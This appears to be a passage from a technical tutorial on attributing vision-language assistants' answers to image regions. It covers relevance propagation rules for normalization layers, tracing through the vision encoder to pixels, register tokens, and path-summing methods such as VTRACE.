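Normalization can leave a gradient-times-input map of the image blank. At the input to the language model's last layer, the image tokens affect the answer only through the normalization layer before attention. The gradient there is generally not zero, but multiplying it by the input and summing over a token's entries gives zero for every image token. Grad-CAM doesn't vanish in the same way because it multiplies each token by a gradient averaged over all the tokens. Where the image tokens enter the model, gradient times input likewise misses whatever the first layer's attention takes directly from them.

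Ali and colleagues proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm's centering and scaling steps:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

### Holding the scaling factor constant

As a remedy, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the factor $1/r$ as a constant during the backward pass, which takes one `detach()` call on the denominator. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a fixed number, and the attributions for the first output become 0.849 and 0. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which is a linear step, so the epsilon rule covers it. For the same vector (3, 4), LayerNorm's first output is −1, and the rule assigns 3 and −4 to the two entries. Both entries belong to the same token, so the token's total still equals the output, −1.

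Ali and colleagues tested the attention rule and the LayerNorm rule separately. The table shows their results on two sets of film reviews. The first number is the area under the probability curve as the most relevant words are restored (higher is better), and the second is the error as the least relevant words are removed (lower is better).

| Rules applied | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 0.847 / 2.10 | 0.920 / 0.87 |
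| Attention only | 0.855 / 2.02 | 0.911 / 0.77 |
| LayerNorm only | 0.907 / 1.78 | 0.935 / 0.69 |
| Both | 0.908 / 1.56 | 0.939 / 0.65 |

The LayerNorm rule alone beat the attention rule alone on both measures in all nine datasets tested, seven of which were text. None of the models was a vision-language assistant, but the algebra is the same for any transformer, so the LayerNorm rule is probably the most important patch to get right.

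AttnLRP derives the same rule differently. It approximates the normalization by a straight line at zero rather than at the actual input. At zero, the derivative of each output with respect to every input entry except the corresponding one is zero, so in this approximation each output depends only on that entry. The entry receives all of the output's relevance, including the part due to the approximation error.

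However, with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, so the straight line predicts an output of 3,000 for an entry of 3, while the true output is 0.849. The derivation shows that the rule fits LRP's framework, but the removal tests are better evidence that it works.

### What the constant hides

An image patch can change the answer by changing the scale of a vector, but the constant-factor rule doesn't count this effect. Suppose the entry 4 in the vector (3, 4) came from a patch. If we remove it, the vector becomes (3, 0) and the first output rises from 0.849 to 1.414. The patch had lowered that output by 0.566, but the rule assigns it zero relevance.

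| | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.543 | −0.543 |
| Constant factor | 0.849 | 0 |
| Effect of the entry, measured by removing it | 0.849 | −0.566 |

The constant-factor rule gives exactly the right value for the first entry but the wrong value for the second. Gradient times input gives a value that is too low for the first entry and nearly right for the second.

In a vector of 4,096 entries, one ordinary entry barely affects the scale, but a very large one can change it substantially. If every entry is 1 and we raise one to 64, the root mean square rises from 1 to 1.41 and every other output shrinks by 29%.

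The final normalization layer scales every logit by the same factor. A patch that changes only this factor can change the model's confidence, but not which word has the highest logit. Halving a logit difference of 4 between two possible words lowers the probability of the preferred word from 0.98 to 0.88.

We can check for a scale effect by removing the patch and running the model twice, once normally and once with every scaling factor fixed at its original value. If the answer's log-probability falls by 2.0 in the normal run and by 0.5 in the fixed run, most of the patch's effect depends on changes of scale, and an LRP map is likely to understate that effect.

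### Tokens with very large activations

The image tokens that draw high attention regardless of the word also have very large activations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues found these activations in channels 1415 and 2533, the same channels as in the underlying language model. They flag a token if either channel is at least 20 times the root mean square of the token's vector. At that threshold, one of the 4,096 channels holds about 10% of the vector's squared length. Most of the flagged tokens lie in the background. Masking the flagged tokens did little harm to the model's performance, whereas masking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably.

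These tokens can distort a gradient map because RMSNorm shrinks the gradient roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the token's vector. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that RMSNorm multiplies the gradient's length by at most $\max_k|\gamma_k|/r$. But the residual connection carries its copy of the gradient past the normalization layer unchanged.

Chen and colleagues found that the first token's gradient at the normalized input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens, and that backpropagating through RMSNorm then shrank it strongly. They measured the gradient of the training loss in text models, so the numbers may differ for a single answer token and for image tokens. But if image tokens behave similarly, the channel weights of a Grad-CAM map computed just after normalization, as in LLaVA-CAM, could come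 mostly from a few background tokens.

LRP has a different problem with tokens that have huge activations in a few channels. The constant-factor rule sends relevance back in proportion to the values, so much of it can end up in those channels. Sun and colleagues found that these activations make a token's normalized vector nearly constant, so a high score there may have little to do with what the patch shows. It helps to flag these tokens before reading a map, then remove any that score highly to see whether the answer changes. Deleting them from every map would go too far, because Kang and colleagues tested average performance, and a particular answer could still depend on one.

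### Normalized queries, keys and block outputs

Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 also normalize each head's query and key vectors before comparing them, and patches written for older models can miss these normalization layers. Without the constant-factor rule there, any relevance that AttnLRP sends to a query or key vector sums to zero over that vector's entries. The map then keeps the half of the relevance that goes to the values but loses the queries' and keys' contribution to each token's total. CP-LRP is unaffected because it sends no relevance to queries or keys.

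Scale effects can also be larger here because a query or key in Qwen 3 has only 128 entries. This might contribute to LXT's first-token problem with Qwen 3, but it can't fully explain the problem if LXT supports Gemma 3, which has the same feature, without a similar warning.

The attention weights come after the normalized queries and keys, so this step doesn't directly affect a layer's link scores in gradient-weighted attention. Normalization after the block does. Gemma 3 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, as well as normalizing the block's input. If $a_i$ is the attention output before this extra step and $g_i$ is the gradient there, then

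$$\sum_{h,j} \alpha_{ij}^{h} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{h}} = g_i \cdot a_i = 0.$$

The link scores from each position therefore sum to zero before the method discards the negative ones. If a position with one head attends to a single image patch with a weight of 1, that link's score is zero even if the patch supplied all the evidence. Holding the output's scaling factor constant, as the LRP fix for normalization does, restores the missing total, so the same fix should help gradient-weighted attention in these models. This follows from the algebra, but we should still check it with deletion scores.

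### Finding the layer where conservation breaks

Ali and colleagues checked conservation by comparing the model's output with the sum of all the input scores. For gradient times input on handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated. With both of their rules, they nearly matched, and the researchers attributed the remaining gaps to biases. A similar check at every layer shows where an error comes from:

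1. Run the model in 32-bit precision with the CP-LRP rules, which should conserve the total even inside attention. Keep the residual stream $h_i^\ell$ and its modified gradient $g_i^\ell$ after each layer.
2. Add up the relevance over every position, including the text and the first token:

$$T_\ell = \sum_i h_i^\ell \cdot g_i^\ell.$$

3. Start at the last layer and compare each $T_\ell$ with the target logit. If the logit is 16, $T_{20}$ is 16.0 and $T_{19}$ is 9.1, the fault is in layer 20.
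4. Within that layer, compare the relevance before and after each operation. Give the residual connection and the block separate copies of the input, so that their gradients stay apart.

The size of the change usually suggests the cause:

| What happens to the total | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Falls to almost zero at a normalization layer | The scaling factor is not constant |
| Doubles at the gate in a feed-forward block | The product lacks the equal-split rule |
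| Changes inside attention | The attention weights are not constant |
| Changes slightly at a linear layer | A bias absorbed some relevance |
| Changes where DeepStack adds image features | The added features hold the difference |

For the last two causes, we can multiply the bias or the added features by their gradient, sum over positions and add the result back. If this closes the gap, nothing is wrong with the code, but an image map for a DeepStack model needs to include the added features' scores.

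Normalization layers and feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, so the totals before and after them should match at each position as well as overall. Checking each position catches errors that cancel across tokens. Recording the sum of absolute scores, $\sum_{i,k} |h_{ik}^\ell g_{ik}^\ell|$, also helps. If that sum jumps while $T_\ell$ stays the same, the layer contains large contributions that cancel.

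Once CP-LRP passes the test, we can switch on AttnLRP's softmax rule and repeat it. The total relevance will now change inside attention, because that rule doesn't conserve relevance among its inputs, but the total should still match everywhere else.

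## Going back through the vision encoder to pixels

Once the backward pass has scored the image tokens, we can draw the scores over the photograph or continue through the vision encoder to the pixels. Most published work on assistants stops at the tokens, including LVLM-Interpret's case study of LLaVA. VTRACE, from Yuan and colleagues, also scores tokens, as does *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which builds on AttnLRP's rules. LXT lists language models and vision transformers separately but no complete assistant, so anyone who wants an LRP map of the pixels has to join the two parts.

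Stopping at the tokens assumes that each image token still describes its own patch.

### How much the encoder mixes patches

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) traced how information spreads between patches in the encoders of models that read simple charts. At the earliest encoder layer, interventions on the vectors of the patches that contained data points succeeded 100% of the time, so those patches still held everything the task required. In deeper layers, the information spread over more and more tokens.

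The language model adds comparatively little mixing. *LatentLens* (2026) compared each token's vector with its starting value. For image tokens, the cosine similarity often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. A trace that covers only the language model therefore misses most of the mixing.

For questions about a single object, the assumption still holds fairly well. Neo and colleagues' experiment supports this, since replacing an object's tokens ruined most answers about it. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced image tokens with an average token in three models and concluded that the information essential for naming and locating an object lies within the object's boundaries, defined to include every token that overlaps the object by at least one pixel.

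Spatial relations can depend on background tokens as well as the objects' tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images of two colored squares and copied image tokens from a second run to swap the information about which square was on the left. Copying only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but also copying the strips of background around them switched it immediately. For a question like "What is to the left of the bus?", a token map that highlights empty road may therefore correctly show which tokens mattered and still mislead someone who reads it as a map of the photograph.

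### Background tokens that describe the whole image

The assumption fails most clearly for a small group of tokens with very long vectors. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them in several large vision transformers, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. In DINOv2, the model they studied most closely, about 2% of the tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens appeared around the middle layers, mostly in uniform background patches that looked like their neighbors.

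To find out what these tokens held, the researchers trained linear models on single tokens. The models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token but only 22.8% from a long one, and long tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. Yet models given a single long token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. The encoder seems to discard what these patches show and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

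If an assistant relies on such a token, the token map will have a bright spot in the sky. These tokens may overlap with the ones Kang and colleagues found in LLaVA, which draw high attention regardless of the word. The two groups need not be the same, because the first arises in the encoder, while Kang and colleagues identified theirs by channels of the language model.

Before reading a map, we can look for unusually long vectors at the encoder's output. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) sets the cutoff at the longest 2% for each model, which is about 12 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. A percentile cutoff flags tokens even when none are unusually long, so it helps to check that the flagged tokens form a separate group by length, as they did in DINOv2.

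To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained the encoder with a few extra tokens, called registers, which took over the storage role and removed the long patch tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining, and reports a better match between a vision-language model's text and the relevant image regions. But both methods change the model, so neither can explain an answer the original model has already given. Registers may also make evidence harder to locate. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the global information can lose its connection to particular patches.

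### Features that enter at later layers

In a DeepStack model, a trace that ends at the language model's input can miss evidence even if every token describes its own patch. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a model that takes features from three levels of its vision encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers.

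Each addition works like a residual connection. Suppose one entry of an image token's vector is 2 when it leaves the first layer, the added feature is 1, and the sum of 3 has relevance 6. LRP gives 4 to the old vector and 2 to the added feature. A map that continues only to the input keeps the 4 and loses the 2. To recover it, we keep the added features $d_i^{k}$ from the forward pass and compute

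$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} d_i^{k} \cdot \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial d_i^{k}},$$

with the modified gradients if we are using LRP. All four sets of features in Qwen3-VL share one grid, so we can add their scores position by position. In the original DeepStack model, the later features come from a larger version of the image with twice the sampling density in each direction, so their scores have to be aligned with the photograph first.

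How much an input-only map loses depends on the image as well as the model. Recoloring an object only in Qwen3-VL's later features never changed the 8B and 32B models' answers about photographs. But when Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on striped shapes, giving the later features the wrong stripe orientation switched 20% of the answers when the main input was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. In another test, blurring both the main input and the later features lowered the 8B and 32B models' accuracy by 50 percentage points each. Restoring only the later features recovered 48 points for the 32B model and 8 for the 8B model. An input-only map of Qwen3-VL is therefore riskiest for fine detail in poor-quality images. In Granite Vision, another model with this design, the later features had somewhat more influence than the input even on ordinary photographs.

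### Continuing to the pixels

For LLaVA-1.5, the rest of the trace has five steps:

1. Turn on gradient tracking for the preprocessed pixel values, and run the encoder, projector and language model in one forward pass. Some LLaVA code runs the encoder with gradients switched off, which has to be changed.
2. Go back through the projector. It works on each position separately, so each image token's relevance returns to one encoder vector. In Qwen3-VL it returns to four, because the projector merges 2 by 2 blocks.
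3. Go back through the encoder from layer 23, where LLaVA reads its features, to layer 1. For LRP, the attention and normalization rules are the same as in the language model. The class token can receive relevance here too, because patches read from it in earlier layers.
4. Go back through the patch embedding, the linear layer that turns a patch's colors into its first vector.
5. Multiply each pixel value by its gradient and add up the three color channels. This gives a map of 336 by 336 scores. Adding up each block of 14 by 14 pixels reduces it to 24 by 24.

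The last two steps are simple enough to write out. If patch $p$ has pixel values $x_p$, the encoder starts from $z_p = W x_p + P_p$, where $P_p$ is a learned position vector. With $g_p$ as the gradient at $z_p$, the pixels receive

$$R_p = x_p \odot W^\top g_p, \qquad \sum_k R_{pk} = (W x_p) \cdot g_p.$$

The total for the patch is the relevance of its content, because the position vector's share, $P_p \cdot g_p$, never reaches the pixels. The encoder's linear layers, unlike Vicuna's, also have biases, so the pixel scores will not add up to the relevance the image tokens received.

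Preprocessing subtracts an average color, so a pixel value of zero means average, not black. Suppose a pixel has normalized red, green and blue values of 2, −1 and 0, with gradients of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives channel scores of 1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to a pixel score of 0.5. The logit is most sensitive to blue, but blue scores zero because its value is average. A gray object close to the average color can therefore look unimportant in a pixel map.

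When the backward pass in a DeepStack model runs to the pixels, it sums the gradients from all entry points inside the encoder, so they do not have to be added by hand. The extra computation is also modest, since LLaVA's encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and its language model has at least 7 billion.

### Multiplying by an encoder matrix

Gradient-weighted attention has no rule for pixels, but we can extend it to the encoder's input patches. The encoder gets its own relevancy matrix $E$, with a row for each output token and a column for each input patch. We multiply the row of image-token scores $r$ from the language model by it:

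$$m = r E.$$

Take two patches, the bus and the street. The language model gives their tokens scores of 0.3 and 0.6, so a token map favors the street. But suppose the street token took in a lot from the bus:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad m = (0.3 + 0.48,\; 0.03 + 0.6) = (0.78,\; 0.63).$$

The bus now has the highest score. The total has risen from 0.9 to 1.41 because the rows of $E$ add up to more than 1. Dividing each row by its sum brings the total back to 0.9 and keeps the bus first, with 0.54 for the bus and 0.36 for the street.

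For LLaVA, $E$ should cover layers 1 to 23 and include the class token. The language model never receives the class token, so we insert a zero for it into $r$ before multiplying and drop its column afterward.

The weakness is that $E$ divides each token's relevance in fixed proportions, regardless of which part of the token the language model used. If the model used only the part of the street token that came from the bus, the bus should get the token's full score of 0.6, but the normalized matrix gives it 0.27. LRP can make this distinction because it keeps a separate score for each component of the token's vector.

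It is also unclear how to weight the attention in $E$. Gradients of the target logit already include all the later steps in the language model, so multiplying by $r$ counts those steps twice. Attention rollout avoids the double counting but gives the same $E$ for every word.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, deal with mixing without going back through the encoder. They combine evidence from several views of the image, each assigning tokens to regions differently, so the map depends less on any one grid. They read words from the image tokens instead of using gradients, but the same averaging could be tried on a gradient map.

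### Why pixel gradients are noisy

A plain gradient map of a vision transformer's pixels often looks like static. *AttnLRP* attributes this to gradient shattering: in a deep network, the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. A one-line function shows how this can happen. Take

$$s = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x).$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. The slope is about −7.8 at $x = 0.500$ and about 10.4 at $x = 0.503$. If two neighboring pixels had these values and each fed such a function, one would look like strong evidence against the answer and the other like strong evidence for it.

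The AttnLRP paper reports no comparable noise in language models and suggests that this may be because text is made of discrete tokens. The patch embedding also adds some texture. Since the pixel gradients in a patch are $W^\top g_p$, every patch shows a mixture of the same learned filters. Summing the scores over each patch removes this texture, but not the noise that arises deeper in the encoder.

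In an early test on an assistant, *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) compared attribution methods on MAGMA, a model with 144 image tokens, using outlined objects from the OpenImages dataset. When gradient times input was continued to the pixels, its precision, the share of relevance inside the outline, fell from 59.1 to 38.0, and its recall fell from 10.8 to 0.2. Guided Grad-CAM, a pixel-level variant of Grad-CAM, had a precision of 56.7 but a recall of only 0.1.

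The outlined objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have a precision of about 56. Gradient times input scored below that at the pixels and barely above it at the tokens. The recall score divides each map by its maximum and then averages the brightness inside the outline, so a few extreme pixels can push it close to zero. Deiseroth and colleagues didn't tune the gradient methods, and MAGMA's encoder is a convolutional network, as Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021) describe in *MAGMA*. The result is a reason to be cautious about untreated pixel gradients, but it isn't evidence about vision transformers or about LRP with rules designed to reduce noise.

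### The gamma rule

Much of the noise comes from large contributions that nearly cancel. The gamma rule reduces it by giving extra weight to the contributions that have the same sign as the output. For a linear layer, let $z_{ij} = w_{ij} x_i$ be what input $i$ contributes to output $z_j$. When $z_j$ is positive,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma\, z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j, \qquad z^{+} = \max(0, z).$$

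When $z_j$ is negative, the rule uses the negative parts instead. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives back the epsilon rule, apart from its stabilizer. For the earlier example, with contributions of 5 and −4.9 and an output relevance of 1, the scores are:

| $\gamma$ | Contribution of 5 | Contribution of −4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −49 |
| 0.05 | 15 | −14 |
| 0.25 | 4.63 | −3.63 |
| 100 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

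The total is 1 in every row. However, a large $\gamma$ removes nearly all the counterevidence, so a pixel map made this way is a poor guide to the evidence against the answer.

*AttnLRP* tested the rule on image classifiers with 3,200 ImageNet photographs. The scores are again the area between the two removal curves, this time for pixels, so higher is better.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
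|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM adaptation | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B-16, switching CP-LRP's rule for linear layers from epsilon to gamma raises the score by 3.53, while switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP raises it by only 0.13. The rule for linear layers therefore matters far more in a vision encoder than the choice between the two LRP variants. KernelSHAP, which hides different combinations of image regions, needed 2,000 samples per image and still scored lower. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored −0.04 on ViT-B-16, no better than a random order. The Grad-CAM adaptation weights the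 last attention map by its gradient, so its low scores are weak evidence of how Grad-CAM performs on token vectors.

The comparison probably overstates the gamma rule's advantage somewhat, because its developers chose its settings with the same kind of removal test. But they also tuned several rivals, and tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It is an open question how much of the gap would remain in an assistant, where a language model follows the encoder.

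### Choosing gamma

The best settings in *AttnLRP* were 0.25 for the patch embedding, which is a convolution, and 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention. The linear layers inside attention kept the epsilon rule. These settings were best for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP, but the paper warns that other models may need different ones. For the softmax in a vision transformer, the paper gives a rule that keeps only positive contributions but needs more computation. When speed matters, it recommends skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does. The difference in the table is small, so skipping the softmax is a sensible default for the encoder.

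LXT doesn't include the gamma rule and borrows it from another library, zennit. Its tutorial tries three values for the convolution (0.1, 0.25 and 100) and five for the linear layers (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1), then suggests comparing the 15 maps by eye. This is fine for a demonstration, but choosing the best-looking map selects for what people expect to see. A safer procedure for an assistant is:

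1. Set aside about 100 image-question pairs like the ones to be explained.
2. Make a map for each of the 15 settings. Keep the epsilon rule in the language model, where AttnLRP needs no other.
3. Add up the scores over patches, remove patches in both orders, and choose the setting with the largest area between the curves. Removing whole patches avoids rewarding a map for its fine texture.
4. Fix the setting before making any maps for the final evaluation, and check that the neighboring settings give similar maps.

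The removals take most of the time. With 20 steps in each order, the full grid needs 60,000 forward passes, so it may be worth tuning the linear layers first and the convolution afterward.

The tutorial assigns the gamma rule by layer type, which can give some layers in LLaVA the wrong rule. In Hugging Face's CLIP, the projections inside attention are ordinary linear layers, so they would get the gamma rule too. We have to exclude them by name to reproduce AttnLRP's settings. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* includes an OpenCLIP example, which is probably a closer starting point for LLaVA's encoder than the ImageNet classifier.

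### LeGrad

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, took a different approach to vision transformers, which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025. Their method never goes to the pixels. At each layer $l$ it averages the tokens and compares the result with a text prompt or class, which gives a score $s^l$. It then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the same layer's attention weights, keeps the positive part, and averages over heads, reading positions and layers:

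$$E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{H(n+1)} \sum_{h,i} \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^{l}_{h,ij}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of patches. Because each gradient covers a single layer, it has little depth in which to shatter. DEX-AR, which Bousselham and Boggust developed later, applies the same idea to the language model.

The table shows results for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. The first two columns measure overlap with annotated objects, in percent.

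| Method | ImageNet outlines | OpenImages | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (an older version) | 33.57 | – | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 | 8.72 | 108 |
| 2021 update rules | 47.47 | 5.87 | 21 |
| LeGrad | 58.66 | 48.38 | 96 |

The gap on OpenImages may partly reflect how the test scores maps. It keeps only what exceeds half of a map's maximum, so, like the soft overlap score for DEX-AR, it penalizes maps with a few bright peaks. When the researchers instead removed the highest-ranked regions from an ImageNet classifier's input, LeGrad still did better than the update rules, but narrowly, with an area under the accuracy curve of 15.20 versus 17.30 (lower is better). The LeGrad comparisons don't include AttnLRP with the gamma rule, so they don't show which of these two methods is better for an encoder.

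Like DEX-AR, LeGrad leaves out the attention weight, so its maps can highlight patches that the model barely attended to. According to *LeGrad*'s supplement, leaving it out also helps, because tokens that receive a lot of attention for internal bookkeeping have gradients close to zero and drop out of the map.

LeGrad explains the encoder's score for how well an image matches a piece of text. An assistant's answer also depends on the question and the language model, so a LeGrad map for "red bus" doesn't explain why LLaVA wrote "red". It can still show what the encoder associates with those words, for comparison with the assistant's own map.

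With SigLIP, another image-text encoder, every method the researchers tried highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. To remove these regions, they made a map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and set the main map to zero wherever the empty-prompt map exceeded 0.8. The problem may carry over to assistants such as Qwen3-VL, whose encoder starts from SigLIP's successor, SigLIP-2, so it makes sense to compare an assistant's map for a question with its map for an uninformative one. Deleting the shared regions is riskier, since an answer may depend on them.

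### When to continue

A token map is usually enough for a question about one clearly visible object. When a bright token appears in an unexpected place, two removal tests can show whether the encoder has moved information there. The first test replaces the image token with an average one and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. The second restores the token, grays out the patch's pixels, and runs the encoder again.

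If replacing the token lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.0 but graying out the pixels in its patch lowers it by only 0.1, the answer depended on the token but hardly on what the patch showed. The evidence probably came from elsewhere in the image, so it is worth continuing the trace back to the pixels. If both changes lower the log-probability by about 2.0, the patch itself matters and the token map locates the evidence correctly. Small differences between the two numbers mean little, because graying out a patch also changes the information other tokens draw from it.

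## When relevance ends on earlier words instead of the image

A trace that reaches the pixels can still miss most of the image's influence on an answer, because that influence can pass through words the model has already written. Suppose someone shows an assistant a photograph of a street crossing and asks whether it is safe to cross. The assistant replies, "The light is red, so no." The word "no" follows almost entirely from "red", but the model wrote "red" because of the traffic light in the photograph.

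To explain "no", we run the finished reply through the model again, with "The light is red, so" as input alongside the question. The backward pass can reach the image through the position of "red" if that position attended to the image tokens. But any relevance that reaches the embedding of "red" stops there, because the word is already in the input and the second run skips the step where the model picked it as the highest-scoring word.

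Say the target for "no" has a relevance of 10. The embedding of "red" receives 8, and the patches showing the traffic light and the street receive 1 each, so both look equally bright in an image map. We then run a second backward pass from the score of "red" minus the score of "green", which gives the light 9 and the street 1. If we divide the 8 from "red" in these proportions, the light ends up with 1 + 7.2 = 8.2 and the street with 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

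The first map is still correct for the narrower question of which parts of the image support "no" once the model has written "The light is red, so". Hardly any do, since the model would probably write "no" after those words even if the photograph showed a green light.

### How much relevance the written words take

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. The model had to find several facts in a long document, and the paper used AttnLRP to trace the final answer back. The model's own reasoning received about 80% of the relevance when the reasoning was short and over 90% when it was longer.

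The share of the document's important tokens that ranked in the top 10% of input tokens fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned before answering. The ranking left out the generated words, so they can't have pushed these tokens down, and the order of the document's tokens had itself become less reliable.

Cropping and rescaling an image map hide this problem, just as they hide a skew toward the first token. The shares of absolute relevance on the image, the question and the earlier words of the reply are therefore worth recording first. If most of the relevance is on the earlier words, they need their own maps.

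### Explaining the whole reply

One way around the problem is to start from the summed log-probability of every word in the reply. "Red" is then a target as well as an input, so the traffic light gets credit for it. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for text models. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the tokens under study masked, then divides the change in the reply's log-probability among those tokens. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks. The test favors DeltaTrace somewhat, because the deletion score measures the likelihood of the whole reply, which is also what DeltaTrace divides.

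The drawback is that every word counts, whether or not the answer depended on it. If the reply began "There is a dog on the pavement", the dog would be bright on the map even though it had nothing to do with "no". GLIMPSE does weight the words, but by their ties to the prompt and the model's confidence, not by how much the answer depended on them. To explain the final answer, we need to know which earlier words it used and what led to each of them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) builds a graph of these links for text models. VTRACE does something similar for vision-language assistants.

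### Direct links in VTRACE

In VTRACE, Yuan and colleagues build a matrix $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ scores the direct contribution of token $i$ to a later token $j$:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; \sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{\ell,h}\, \tilde f_i^{\,\ell,h} \cdot a_j^{\ell}\big)}{\lVert a_j^{\ell} \rVert}, \qquad i < j.$$

Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$, and $a_j$ is the attention block's output at position $j$. The vector $\tilde f_i$ is token $i$'s contribution to later positions, which is its value vector after the output matrix. VTRACE subtracts the average over all image tokens from an image token's vector, and the average over the prompt's text from a prompt token's vector. A link therefore scores highly if the token's vector differs from the average for its type and the difference points in the same direction as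 the block's whole output.

The target logit doesn't appear in this formula. VTRACE measures what went into a position, so unlike a backward pass from a logit difference, it can't distinguish evidence for "red" over "blue" from evidence for "red" over "orange". The formula also uses the attention output at token $j$'s own position, but the model predicts token $j$ one position earlier. Anyone reimplementing the method should check whether the code shifts the positions.

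### Adding up the indirect paths

VTRACE next divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat W$, then sums over paths of every length:

$$R = \gamma \hat W + \gamma^2 \hat W^2 + \gamma^3 \hat W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - I.$$

The entries of $\hat W^2$ cover paths with two links, those of $\hat W^3$ cover paths with three, and so on. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths and defaults to 1. Because links only run forward, no path in a sequence of $T$ tokens can have more than $T - 1$ links, so the series is finite and the formula on the right is exact.

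Take the traffic-light patch, "red" and "no", in that order. Suppose the normalized links are 0.8 from the patch to "red", 1 from "red" to "no", and 0.1 from the patch directly to "no". With $\gamma = 1$,

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

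The sum raises the traffic light patch's contribution to "no" from 0.1 to 0.9. A street patch with a direct link of 0.3 to "no" and no link to "red" would rank above the traffic light before the sum and below it afterward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the traffic light would get 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25.

VTRACE scores a token by multiplying the token's total contribution to the chosen answer tokens by 1 plus everything the token received from earlier tokens. A path that runs from one patch through another counts toward both patches' scores, so the scores don't add up to a fixed total as LRP's do.

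Yuan and colleagues give an example in which an officer's cap was decisive. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when they counted only direct links, 51st when they followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when they summed all paths, because words such as "wearing" and "badge" had carried the evidence forward. They also found that the image's share of the answer's credit rose from 0.7% with direct links to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths.

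As in gradient-weighted attention, the path sum alone gives early tokens higher scores simply because more routes lead from them. If every link were 0.001, a token with 1,000 others between it and the answer would contribute 2.7 times as much as the token just before the answer. Multiplying by what a token received raises the scores of later tokens, because they receive more. When all links are equal, the two effects cancel and every token gets the same score. Real links vary, so some bias toward early or late tokens could remain. Moving the same small photograph around a blank canvas would test for this bias here too.

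### Putting image and text on one scale

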